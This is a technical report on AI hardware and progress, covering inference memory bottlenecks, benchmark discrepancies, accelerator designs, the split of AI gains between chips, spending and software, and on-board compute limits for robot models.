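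Inference performance has grown faster than arithmetic performance, as one would expect if memory is the bottleneck, because extra memory, faster links and lower-precision numbers add capacity that extra FLOP/s would not. If arithmetic limited agents, the two measures would have grown at about the same rate. Total memory bandwidth has also grown quickly, because companies buy more chips each year as well as better ones. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* cites an Epoch estimate that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown 4.1 times a year.

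The 4.6-fold growth is a poor guide to later years. The number of chips linked together will not jump from 8 to 72 again, and weights can shrink only a little below 4 bits. Epoch expects the next step, from the GB300 to Rubin, to raise capacity per chip 2.2 times. The capacity added by new sales is already growing more slowly than the total. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier.

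The index is also an estimate of what hardware could do with good software. When Epoch checked it against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted output. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the growth rate would not change. But engineers have had longer to tune software for older chips, so those chips may come closer to their predicted output. In that case, actual capacity grew less than 4.6 times.

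### Why benchmarks disagree

Blackwell's advantage over the H200 ranges from about 4 to 41 times in tests on real models. The largest figure comes from AgentPerf, a benchmark in which Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. The requests average about 27,000 tokens, and according to NVIDIA the model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GPU on the GB300 and 1.4 on the H200. The advantage per megawatt is smaller, about 24 times.

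| Measure | Newer system | Gain over the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | B200 | 1.7 times |
| Peak 8-bit speed | B200 | 2.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, tokens per GPU | B200 | more than 4 times |
| Inference Performance Index | GB300 | 8 times |
| DeepSeek-R1, tokens per dollar at 75 tokens a second per user | GB200 rack | 15 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agents per GPU | GB300 rack | 41 times |

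Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the speed required in each test. An H200 needs at least 14.6 milliseconds to read the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example, so on its own it cannot give a user more than about 69 tokens a second. If a test required 65, the H200 would have time to read very few caches, and the B200 would look many times better. If the test required 75, the H200 could not meet it at all, and the ratio would be infinite. A huge multiple can therefore mean that the older system was close to its limit.

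The same effect may explain a recent result for Rubin. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that NVIDIA measured more than ten times the GB300's output per watt when Rubin ran Kimi K3 at the same response speed. That is far above Epoch's figure of 2.2 times per chip, but NVIDIA's result is preliminary and covers one model at one speed, so Epoch's figure is the safer basis for a forecast.

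Software can matter as much as hardware. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) reports that AMD's MI355X produced 192 tokens a second running the model Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and 3,660 in May. The gain, on the same chip, came from three changes to an open-source program. Benchmarks from a chip's first months can therefore badly understate the speed it will eventually reach.

### More memory and more links

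The simplest response to the memory wall is to attach more HBM. NVIDIA did this with the H200, which Patel and Singh estimate sells for roughly $5,000 more than the H100. AMD has gone further with the MI455X, which has 432 gigabytes to Rubin's 288 and a bandwidth of 23.3 terabytes a second. AMD claims the chip produces up to 30% more tokens per GPU than Rubin on DeepSeek-R1, according to PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*. AMD compared its own laboratory measurement with a result NVIDIA had published earlier. In the test, all requests are available at the start and nobody is waiting for a quick reply, so the result is weak evidence of how the chips would compare when running chatbots or agents.

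HBM is scarce and expensive, and its stacks have to sit right beside the processor, so the length of the processor's edges limits how many fit. Qualcomm's AI200 uses LPDDR instead, with 768 gigabytes on a card. The card can hold very large caches at a lower cost but reads them more slowly, so it suits users who can wait.

Rack-scale links also address the problem by letting many chips pool their memory. SemiAnalysis measured a B200 running DeepSeek-R1 at 941 tokens a second in an ordinary 8-GPU server and at 4,130 in a 72-GPU rack, according to Wing. But the advantage disappears in the results that NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists for the industry benchmark MLPerf, where an 8-GPU B200 server produced about 7,300 tokens a second per GPU with DeepSeek-R1 and a 72-GPU rack of GB200s produced about 6,800. The most likely explanation is again the required speed. If users can wait, a small server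 can collect large batches and use its arithmetic units well. Links help most when each user needs quick answers or has a long conversation.

The links between chips are still slower than memory. A Blackwell chip exchanges 1.8 terabytes a second with neighboring chips, less than a quarter of what it can read from its own HBM. Engineers have to divide a model so that little data crosses between chips, and buyers have to power and cool 72 GPUs as a single machine.

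### Memory on the processor itself

Another approach is to replace HBM with SRAM, the kind of memory in a processor's cache. SRAM sits on the same silicon as the arithmetic units and is much faster. But it takes up far more space, because each bit needs six transistors, while a bit of DRAM needs one transistor and a capacitor.

Groq's first chip has only 230 megabytes of SRAM but reads it at 80 terabytes a second, ten times the B200's bandwidth. Its roofline corner at 16 bits is 2.4 operations per byte, compared with 281 on the B200, so one user can occupy nearly half of its arithmetic capacity. Patel and Singh report about 300 tokens a second per user on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, roughly ten times an H100's speed. Storing the model took 576 chips in nine racks, and each token used about 1 to 3 joules. In NVIDIA's Llama test, the B200 used about 0.1 joules per token, assuming it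 drew its rated 1,000 watts, although it is a newer chip and gave each user a sixth of the speed.

In December 2025 NVIDIA agreed to license Groq's technology and hired its core engineers, a deal reportedly worth about $20 billion. The Groq 3, which NVIDIA announced three months later, has 500 megabytes of SRAM and a bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second, according to AI Central's *The Inference Stack* (2026). Storing the 70-gigabyte model would still take 140 of these chips.

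NVIDIA can use the Groq chip alongside its GPUs. Its Dynamo software can split the two phases of inference, sending prefill to chips with fast arithmetic and decode to chips with high memory bandwidth. The prefill chips then have to send the cache to the decode chips. Operators also have to guess how many of each kind to buy, and agents make that difficult. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that the amount of arithmetic an agent needs per unit of bandwidth or memory capacity varies substantially with its task and model.

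Cerebras makes the world's largest chip, a whole silicon wafer with 57 times the area of an H100. The chip holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM and reads it at 21,000 terabytes a second. At six transistors per bit, that memory takes up about half of the wafer's four trillion transistors. The 70-gigabyte model would fill most of two wafers. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to a contract worth over $10 billion for 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028, mainly for models that write long chains of reasoning. Buyers are evidently willing to pay for faster output for each user, even if batching on GPUs gives cheaper tokens.

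### Computing inside memory, and stacking

Designers can also move some arithmetic into the memory chips, so that only results travel to the processor. This could save a lot of energy. Patel and Singh cite measurements from older, 45-nanometer chips, where reading 64 bits from separate DRAM took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules and an arithmetic operation took only a few. The method suits the key-value cache especially well, because the chip does little arithmetic on each byte of it.

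Patel and Singh consider computing in memory the most promising near-term answer to the memory wall, as an addition to GPUs rather than a replacement. But memory factories build transistors to hold charge cheaply, so arithmetic units made there are slow, and they take space away from storage. Prefill and large batches would still need a conventional accelerator. Qualcomm's AI250, planned for 2027, is a related design that places computation close to the memory. Qualcomm claims it will have more than ten times the effective bandwidth, but the product has not been released.

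3D stacking puts the memory directly on top of the processor. HBM is also a vertical stack, but it sits beside the processor and connects through the processor's edge. Connections across the whole surface could be far more numerous and much shorter. AMD already sells CPUs with extra cache stacked this way. Stacking memory on accelerators is harder because of heat. A chip like Rubin reportedly draws 2,300 watts, and DRAM loses its contents faster as it warms up, so it has to refresh them more often, which takes time and power.

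## How much of AI's progress comes from hardware?

If Epoch AI's long-run estimates are right, better chips account for only about an eighth of the growth in what developers get out of a training run. Larger budgets and longer runs account for a little under half, and better software accounts for about the same share. The software estimate is the weakest of the three, and some of what it measures depends on hardware.

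### Four inputs to a training run

The compute in a training run depends on how much computing a dollar buys, how much the developer spends on chips, and how long the chips run. AI progress also depends on software, which here includes training data as well as algorithms. Researchers measure software improvements by how much they reduce the compute needed. If a new method reaches a given score with a third of the compute, it counts as a threefold gain. Multiplying the actual compute by all such gains gives the *effective compute*.

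Training compute for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The rates for chips, duration and software come from an Epoch AI study of how long training runs last. Because the inputs multiply, the last column gives each one's share of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

| Input | Growth per year | Share of growth |
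|---|---|---|
| Better chips (computing per dollar) | 1.35 times | 12% |
| More spending on chips | 2.2 times | 31% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 times | 13% |
| Better software | 3 times | 44% |
| Effective compute | about 12 times | 100% |

This split is rough because the rates cover different periods and the spending figure is what remains of the 4.1 after dividing by the rates for chips and duration. The study's range for software is 2 to 6 times a year, which would put the share of progress from better chips between 9% and 14%.

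Training time is closer to its limit than the other inputs to training compute. A developer that trains for too long ends up with a worse model than a rival that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects leading developers to reach it around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. After that, they would have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

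### More chips or better ones

The world's supply of AI computing has grown more slowly than the amount used in the largest training runs. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter had doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. An earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year used data starting in 2022, so it included that rush.

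These figures are in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates by dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips sold. By January 2026 the total had passed 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and running those chips would take more than 10 gigawatts.

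Epoch AI estimates that computing per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. If that rate also holds for the period since 2024, spending has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year (2.5 / 1.49). On a logarithmic scale, better chips would then account for 44% of the growth in computing and higher spending for 56%. Given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate, the chips' share could be anywhere from a third to a little over half.

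Hardware improvement looks larger per chip than per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips sold grew by a factor of 1.2 between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, while their combined computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.9. The average chip was therefore 2.4 times as fast, but it also cost about 1.5 times as much. Buyers spent 1.8 times as much in total and got 1.6 times as much computing for each dollar. The per-dollar figure is the fairer measure of technical progress, since a chip that is faster because it contains twice as much silicon also costs more to make.

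That year also overstates how much better chips usually contribute, because most of NVIDIA's customers were moving to Blackwell. By contrast, recent growth in Google's TPU capacity came mostly from more chips. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The combined capacity of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip was only about 20% faster.

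The leading AI companies have increased their compute faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that spending on compute is roughly quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could still expand their share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that they will run out of room to do this, perhaps within a few years. Their growth will then depend much more directly on how many chips the world makes.

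### Estimates of software progress

The best-known estimate of software progress comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They collected data on hundreds of language models and fitted a formula relating performance to compute and time. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, falling by a factor of about 22,000 over roughly a decade. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues set out to explain this estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

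In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho has since criticized the method. The formula assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Newer models also tend to have both newer software and more compute, so a fit to past models can easily attribute the effects of one to the other. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for such biases could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

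Studying a family of models that share a recipe and differ mainly in size can reduce the second problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this with Meta's LLaMA models, treating a model's capability as k ln C + b, where C is training compute. Comparing models within a family gives k, the benefit of extra compute with the software held fixed. Progress that compute cannot explain is counted as a rise in b, and a rise of Δb a year means a yearly software gain of e^(Δb/k). For the first LLaMA family, k is 0.18 and Δb is 0.30, which gives a gain of about 5 times a year. Llama 2 gives 4 times. The 95% ranges are 2 to 10 for the first family and 1 to 10 for Llama 2, where 1 means no progress.

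Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) uses an experiment instead of statistics. They chose a published model recipe and a public dataset to represent each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025. They then trained new models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two would give a 44-fold gain, but the paper's annual rate implies that the newest recipe and data together gained only about 15-fold. Multiplying separately measured gains can therefore badly overstate progress.

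Neither number covers *post-training*, the later stages that turn a model that predicts text into one that reasons and follows instructions. Ho's best guess with those stages included is 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At that rate, the gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would be almost a million-fold, although the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks better data explains much of this, including data from *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

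That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation counts as software progress for the smaller model, but it depends on the hardware already used to train the larger one.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Ho's 2024 estimate also assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption with small models by removing improvements one at a time from a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

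They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that dominated language modeling before 2017, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a lenient accuracy target and 29 times less to reach a stricter one.

The reason lies in the shape of the scaling laws, the formulas for how error falls as compute grows. Apart from a minimum that no model can get below, the LSTM's error is aC^(−α) and the transformer's is bC^(−β). Setting the two errors equal and solving for the transformer's compute shows that its saving grows in proportion to

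C^(1 − α/β),

where C is the compute that the LSTM uses. If the exponents were the same, the saving would be constant. The transformer's exponent is larger, so its advantage keeps growing with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to about 10^22 operations, the 2023 level in the long-run trend for notable models (the very largest used far more), and found a total software gain of 3,360 times since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data contributed another 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Both matter more at large scale, so for a researcher limited to 10^16 operations, the total gain could be just 20 times, less than the gain from ten years of Moore's law.

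Measured software progress can continue even when no one invents anything new. Developers increase training compute 4.1-fold each year, and that alone raises a current transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM by 63% a year. Its advantage over a slightly older transformer stays constant at twofold.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations. Developers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. Scale also cannot explain all of the progress. Ho notes that models improved a great deal over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. But Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have spare capacity.

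| Estimate | Method | Software gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | formula fitted to hundreds of past models | 2.8 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | effect of compute measured within model families | 4–5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments extrapolated to about 10^22 operations | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | recipes and datasets combined at small scale | 1.6 times |
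| Ho's current guess | judgment, with post-training included | 10 times |

Three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress give similar halving times, of 6 to 8 months, but they may not confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that two of them concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

If the scale-dependent account is right, the 44% share for software in the first table cannot really be separated from the share for compute. The extra chips would have produced much less progress without the transformer, which would have saved little compute on fewer chips.

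### Experiments, reinforcement learning and inference

Developers also need hardware to find better software. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' research compute went into the final runs that produced released models. They took total spending for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai from stock-market filings, and estimated the cost of each final run from the number of operations, the chips' probable speed, and the rental price of a chip.

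| Company | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, and models the companies never released. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because much of it depends on a guess about one video model. These are shares of spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final training runs probably took a larger share of the computing operations.

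Hardware also contributes to progress through experiments, which the size of the final training run doesn't measure. A company with more chips can test more ideas and test them at a larger scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the larger scale matters a lot, because small experiments would miss some of the best ideas or even make them look worse than existing methods.

Reinforcement learning is another large use of chips. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Much of the work is generating the attempts. This is inference, so it depends heavily on memory. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and more reinforcement learning. The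 use of reinforcement learning grew from a low base, and according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI, Anthropic and others expected in early 2025 that this growth would reach the limits of their computing infrastructure within one or two years.

The models produced by this training also use more compute for each answer, because they write out long chains of reasoning first. In a 2025 estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and Arden Berg equate the switch to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. An analysis that covers only training would attribute this gain entirely to software, but operators also need more chip time to answer each question.

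### Did hardware cause the 2024 acceleration?

AI capabilities started to improve faster in 2024, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, trying 5,000 possible dates for the change in slope. In the best fit, the record rises 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards.

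The 90% range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the breakpoint could lie anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines fit better than one in about 90% of resampled datasets, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. But Epoch did not compare them with a smooth curve, so the acceleration may have been more gradual than the fit implies. A separate measure, the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, gives some support for an acceleration. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Its growth sped up by 40% around October 2024.

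Better chips cannot explain the timing. The recent jump in computing per dollar came with Blackwell chips, and Epoch AI's sales data include none before the last quarter of 2024. Developers must have trained the record-setting models of spring 2024 on older hardware.

The number of chips is a more likely explanation. Quarterly spending on H100s rose from $1.8 billion in early 2023 to $16.1 billion a year later. Companies needed months to install the chips and train models on them, so the benefits would have come in 2024.

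This explanation fits poorly with what happened next. Growth in new capacity fell from about 6 times a year to 2.5, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, while the index rose nearly twice as fast. Growth in the total stock of chips slowed later and more gently than growth in sales, so the mismatch is smaller than these figures suggest, but progress still sped up as hardware growth slowed. Progress did not slow down later either. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, 12 points more than Gemini 3 Pro had scored ten months earlier. That is about 14 points a year, if Epoch's updates to the index between the two scores made little difference.

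Reasoning models fit the later part of the acceleration much better. GPT-4o scored 128 in May 2024, and o1, which shares its base model, scored 142 that December. At the earlier rate, that 14-point gain would have taken about 20 months. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, after the April breakpoint, but the breakpoint partly results from the slow progress before it. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and 13 months later the record was only 127.3.

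Most likely, a new training method determined when progress sped up, and the chips already in data centers determined how quickly developers could use it. OpenAI probably could not have scaled up reinforcement learning so fast without the chips bought in 2023. Yet the record rose by less than two points while those chips were arriving.

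## What can a robot sense and compute on board?

With well-tuned software, a robot's own computer can run a model of 3 or 4 billion parameters about 20 times a second. A data center can run much larger models at that speed, mainly because its accelerators have faster memory. NVIDIA's best robot module, the Jetson T5000, does 16-bit arithmetic about a ninth as fast as the B200, a data-center accelerator, but has only one twenty-ninth of its memory bandwidth.

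### One user, a battery and a deadline

A data center saves memory bandwidth by batching many users' requests. A robot's computer cannot, because its only user is the robot.

A robot's computer shares a battery with the motors. At its maximum of 130 watts, a T5000 uses about 1 kilowatt-hour in an eight-hour shift, while a B200 would use 8 to 10 kilowatt-hours. Robot computers therefore use low-power LPDDR memory. The T5000 does about as many 16-bit operations per watt as the B200, but has less than a third of the memory bandwidth per watt.

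A robot also has to act on time. A glass that falls from a 75-centimeter table hits the floor in 0.4 seconds. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) points out that a slow robot might spill hot coffee on someone, whereas a slow language model annoys its user. The robot must also compute at regular intervals, because its motors need a new target in every cycle. Jetson Thor modules, which include the T5000, can reserve part of their GPU for critical work so that less urgent programs don't delay it.

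### Layers of control

Engineers split a robot's control between models because its tasks have different deadlines. A large, slow model can set the goals, since an instruction like "carry the bowls to the counter" stays valid for a minute. A small, fast model controls the body, where a slipping foot needs a correction within milliseconds.

Figure's *Helix* (2025) describes a system of two neural networks that controls the company's humanoid robots. A 7-billion-parameter model processes the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second and condenses the relevant information into a list of numbers. A second network, with 80 million parameters, combines the latest list with new camera images and sets targets for the upper body 200 times a second. Because the list is often slightly out of date when the second network uses it, Figure trained the two networks with a time gap between their inputs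 that matches this delay.

A later version, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, also controls the legs. It adds a third network, with 10 million parameters, that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. This network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure trained it in simulation to imitate more than 1,000 hours of human movement.

The table shows how much memory bandwidth each layer would need if it read 16-bit parameters from memory on every cycle. The sizes of the first two networks come from the original Helix.

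| Layer | Job | Cycles a second | Parameters | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow model | interpret the scene and instruction | 7–9 | 7 billion | about 110 GB/s |
| Fast model | set targets for the joints | 200 | 80 million | 32 GB/s |
| Body controller | balance and contact | 1,000 | 10 million | 20 GB/s |

Running the 7-billion-parameter model 200 times a second would need 2,800 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, ten times what a T5000 can supply. All three layers together need about 160 gigabytes a second. A planner such as Gemini Robotics ER 2 can sit above them and take seconds to choose the next step. π0.7 computes a new list of movements every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, which is faster than a planner but slower than Helix's slow model.

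### The Jetson Thor modules

NVIDIA released the T5000 in August 2025 and has since added or announced three smaller modules. All four use the Blackwell design, like the B200. Speeds in the table are in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second.

| Module | Available | Sparse FP4 | Dense FP16 | Memory | Bandwidth | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5000 | August 2025 | 2,070 | 258 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 130 W |
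| T4000 | early 2026 | 1,200 | 150 | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 70 W |
| T3000 | early 2027 | 865 | about 108 | 32 GB | 273 GB/s | 65–70 W |
| T2000 | early 2027 | 400 | about 50 | 16 GB | 137 GB/s | 40 W |

NVIDIA advertises the sparse 4-bit speeds. *NVIDIA Jetson Thor Series* (Pathak, 2025) lists a dense 16-bit speed for the T5000 that is an eighth of the advertised figure, and the table assumes the same ratio for the two unreleased modules. Their power figures come from ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces Expanded Jetson Thor Lineup with Mid-Range T3000 and T2000 Modules* and from Callaghan (2026), an executive at a company that builds computers around these modules. Both sources differ from NVIDIA's specifications in places. Callaghan lists the T5000 at 140 watts, and ServeTheHome's table gives the three larger modules a bandwidth of 237 gigabytes a second, apparently a misprint for 273.

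The three larger modules have the same memory bandwidth because they have the same connection to memory. It is 256 bits wide, and each line carries about 8.5 billion bits a second, for a total of 273 gigabytes a second. The T2000's connection is half as wide.

### Reading a model from memory

A model with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A T5000 reads memory at 273 gigabytes a second, so it needs 22 milliseconds to read the model once. A B200, at 8 terabytes a second, needs 0.75 milliseconds. These are the minimum times for one pass through the model on each chip, because under the roofline rule the slower of arithmetic and memory sets the pace.

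The number of passes matters just as much. Suppose the model controls two arms with 14 degrees of freedom in total, plans 50 movements at a time, and writes each number as a separate token, the way a chatbot writes text. It needs 700 passes, which take at least 15 seconds on the T5000, to produce one second of motion at 50 movements a second.

π0, the 2024 ancestor of π0.7, avoids this by reading its large vision and language parts once. Only the action expert, with 300 million parameters, runs repeatedly, refining all 50 movements together in ten rounds. Each round reads 0.6 gigabytes, which takes about 2.2 milliseconds.

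*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a full run of π0 takes at least 53 milliseconds on Jetson Thor, 6 on an H100 and 3 on a B100, which shares Thor's Blackwell architecture. On Thor, the small action expert accounts for half of that time. On an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, a carefully tuned version of π0 reached 73–83% of the speed that the same method predicted.

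The same arithmetic gives a minimum inference time for π0.7, which normally runs on an H100. Reading all of its parameters once and the action expert's parameters four more times would take about 61 milliseconds on a T5000 at 16 bits. That is well within the 240-millisecond delay that the model can handle, so memory bandwidth alone does not rule out running it on board.

### When images make arithmetic the limit

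Images raise arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte of memory traffic, because the chip processes all their tokens together, as it does with a prompt. π0 turns each camera image into 256 tokens, so three cameras and a short instruction produce about 800. Jiang and colleagues put the intensity at 543 operations per byte for π0's language part and 54 for its action expert, which handles only 50 tokens.

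An RTX 4090 needs about 164 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, and an H100 about 295. On both, arithmetic limits the image and language stages, and memory limits the action expert. Thor has so little bandwidth that memory limits all three stages. Jiang and colleagues assumed that Thor does 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, well above NVIDIA's figure of 258 trillion. Memory still limits all three stages with NVIDIA's figure, because the threshold is then 945 operations per byte, well above the stages' maximum of 543.

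More cameras would push even a T5000 past that threshold. Eight cameras and the instruction would produce about 2,080 tokens, and a language part with 2 billion parameters would need about 8.3 trillion operations to process them. At peak speed, the T5000 would take 32 milliseconds to do those operations, compared with 15 milliseconds to read the parameters.

One model can also hit different limits on different chips. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) calculated minimum times for a model that steers a lunar rover. The minimum was 108 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, a newer desktop card, where arithmetic was the limit, and 340 milliseconds on Thor, where memory was the limit. Thor's minimum was longer even though the calculation assumed it had slightly faster 16-bit arithmetic. The model's measured time on the RTX 5090 was 225 milliseconds,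 about twice the calculated minimum.

### The T3000 as a test

If memory bandwidth is the main limit, a chip with the same bandwidth but much less arithmetic speed should run robot models almost as fast. NVIDIA says the T3000 has "similar inference performance" to the T5000 on language models, VLAs and world models. The T3000's peak arithmetic speed is only 42% of the T5000's, and ServeTheHome suggests that the two perform similarly because they have the same memory bandwidth. Forecr's *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson T3000 & T2000* (2026), from a company that sells Jetson computers, puts the T3000 at 90% of the T5000's performance.

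For π0, that figure is plausible. The T3000 reaches its peak arithmetic rate at only about 395 operations per byte, so arithmetic would become the limit for the language part, whose time would rise from 20 to about 28 milliseconds. The other two stages would take as long as before, so the total would rise from 53 to about 60 milliseconds, or 88% of the T5000's speed.

The T3000 is not yet on sale, but there are measurements for the T4000, which has 58% of the T5000's peak speed and the same memory bandwidth. NVIDIA reports that the T4000 runs the robot model GR00T N1.5 at 92% of the T5000's speed, which fits well with memory bandwidth being the main limit. On language models, it runs at 66% to 92% of the T5000's speed. The lower results may come from tests that processed several requests at once, which makes arithmetic speed matter more, or from the T4000's lower power limit.

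Comparing Thor with its predecessor, Jetson AGX Orin, gives similarly mixed evidence. NVIDIA advertises 7.5 times as much AI compute for Thor, but its specifications list only 1.33 times as much memory bandwidth (273 gigabytes a second, up from 204.8). Llama 3.1 8B runs 1.34 times as fast on Thor, almost the same as the increase in bandwidth, but GR00T N1.5 runs 2.7 times as fast and another language model 4.9 times.

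*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the best independent comparison, ran the same robot models on a T5000 and on an AMD computer with nearly the same bandwidth. The T5000 has 4.4 times the AMD chip's peak 16-bit speed. With unoptimized software, it was 2.0 to 2.5 times as fast on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. If only bandwidth mattered, it would have been about 1.1 times as fast. Part of the gap came from software that made poor use of the AMD chip, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of arithmetic speed. NVIDIA's claim is believable for a robot with two or three low-resolution cameras, but the difference would probably be noticeable on a robot with many cameras.

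### Measured delays

Xu and colleagues timed 18 open models on the T5000, giving each the same two camera images and instruction. With optional optimizations turned off, one call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. A slow call is acceptable if it produces enough movements, so they divided the time by the number of movements and compared the result with the 50 milliseconds that each movement lasts in LIBERO, a simulated test. Only 10 of 19 configurations took no more than 50 milliseconds per movement.

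Model size explained 9% of the variation in the logarithm of the delay, and the number of passes mattered far more. VLA-0 (3.8 billion parameters) writes its movements as ordinary digits and needs 208 tokens per call. GR00T N1.7 (3.1 billion parameters) refines all its movements together and is 53 times as fast.

Software tuning made the π0.5 model 7.2 times as fast on the same chip. The first step combined thousands of small GPU operations, so the CPU issued 15 commands instead of 13,000. Specialized software and shorter number formats provided the rest of the speedup. Most models have no such software yet. The fastest version, which uses 4-bit parameters, exists for only two of the 18 models.

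After tuning, memory bandwidth still limited the speed of the action expert. But inefficient software limited the image and language stages on the T5000, and preparing the images on the CPU took up 39% of GR00T N1.7's time. Faster memory would speed up only part of the process. The calculations by Jiang and colleagues leave out CPU work and software overhead, so they make memory look like a bigger bottleneck than it is in practice.

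The table adds results from other papers. They used different inputs and measured different parts of the process, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Hardware | Time per call |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, before and after tuning | Jetson T5000 | 318 ms, then 44 ms |
| GR00T N1.7, before and after tuning | Jetson T5000 | 119 ms, then 46 ms |
| VLA-0 | Jetson T5000 | 6.3 s |
| LiteVLA-H, one action token | Jetson AGX Orin | 51 ms |
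| TurboVLA | RTX 4090 | about 31 ms |
| Lunar rover model | RTX 5090 | 225 ms |
| OpenVLA, optimized (2025) | A100 | 321 ms |

### Smaller models and shorter numbers

The simplest way to meet the deadline is to use a smaller model. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes one that runs 32 times a second on an RTX 4090 and uses less than a gigabyte of the card's memory. The timing starts once the images are on the GPU, so it excludes the preparation that took so much of GR00T N1.7's time. An RTX 4090 also has almost four times Thor's memory bandwidth.

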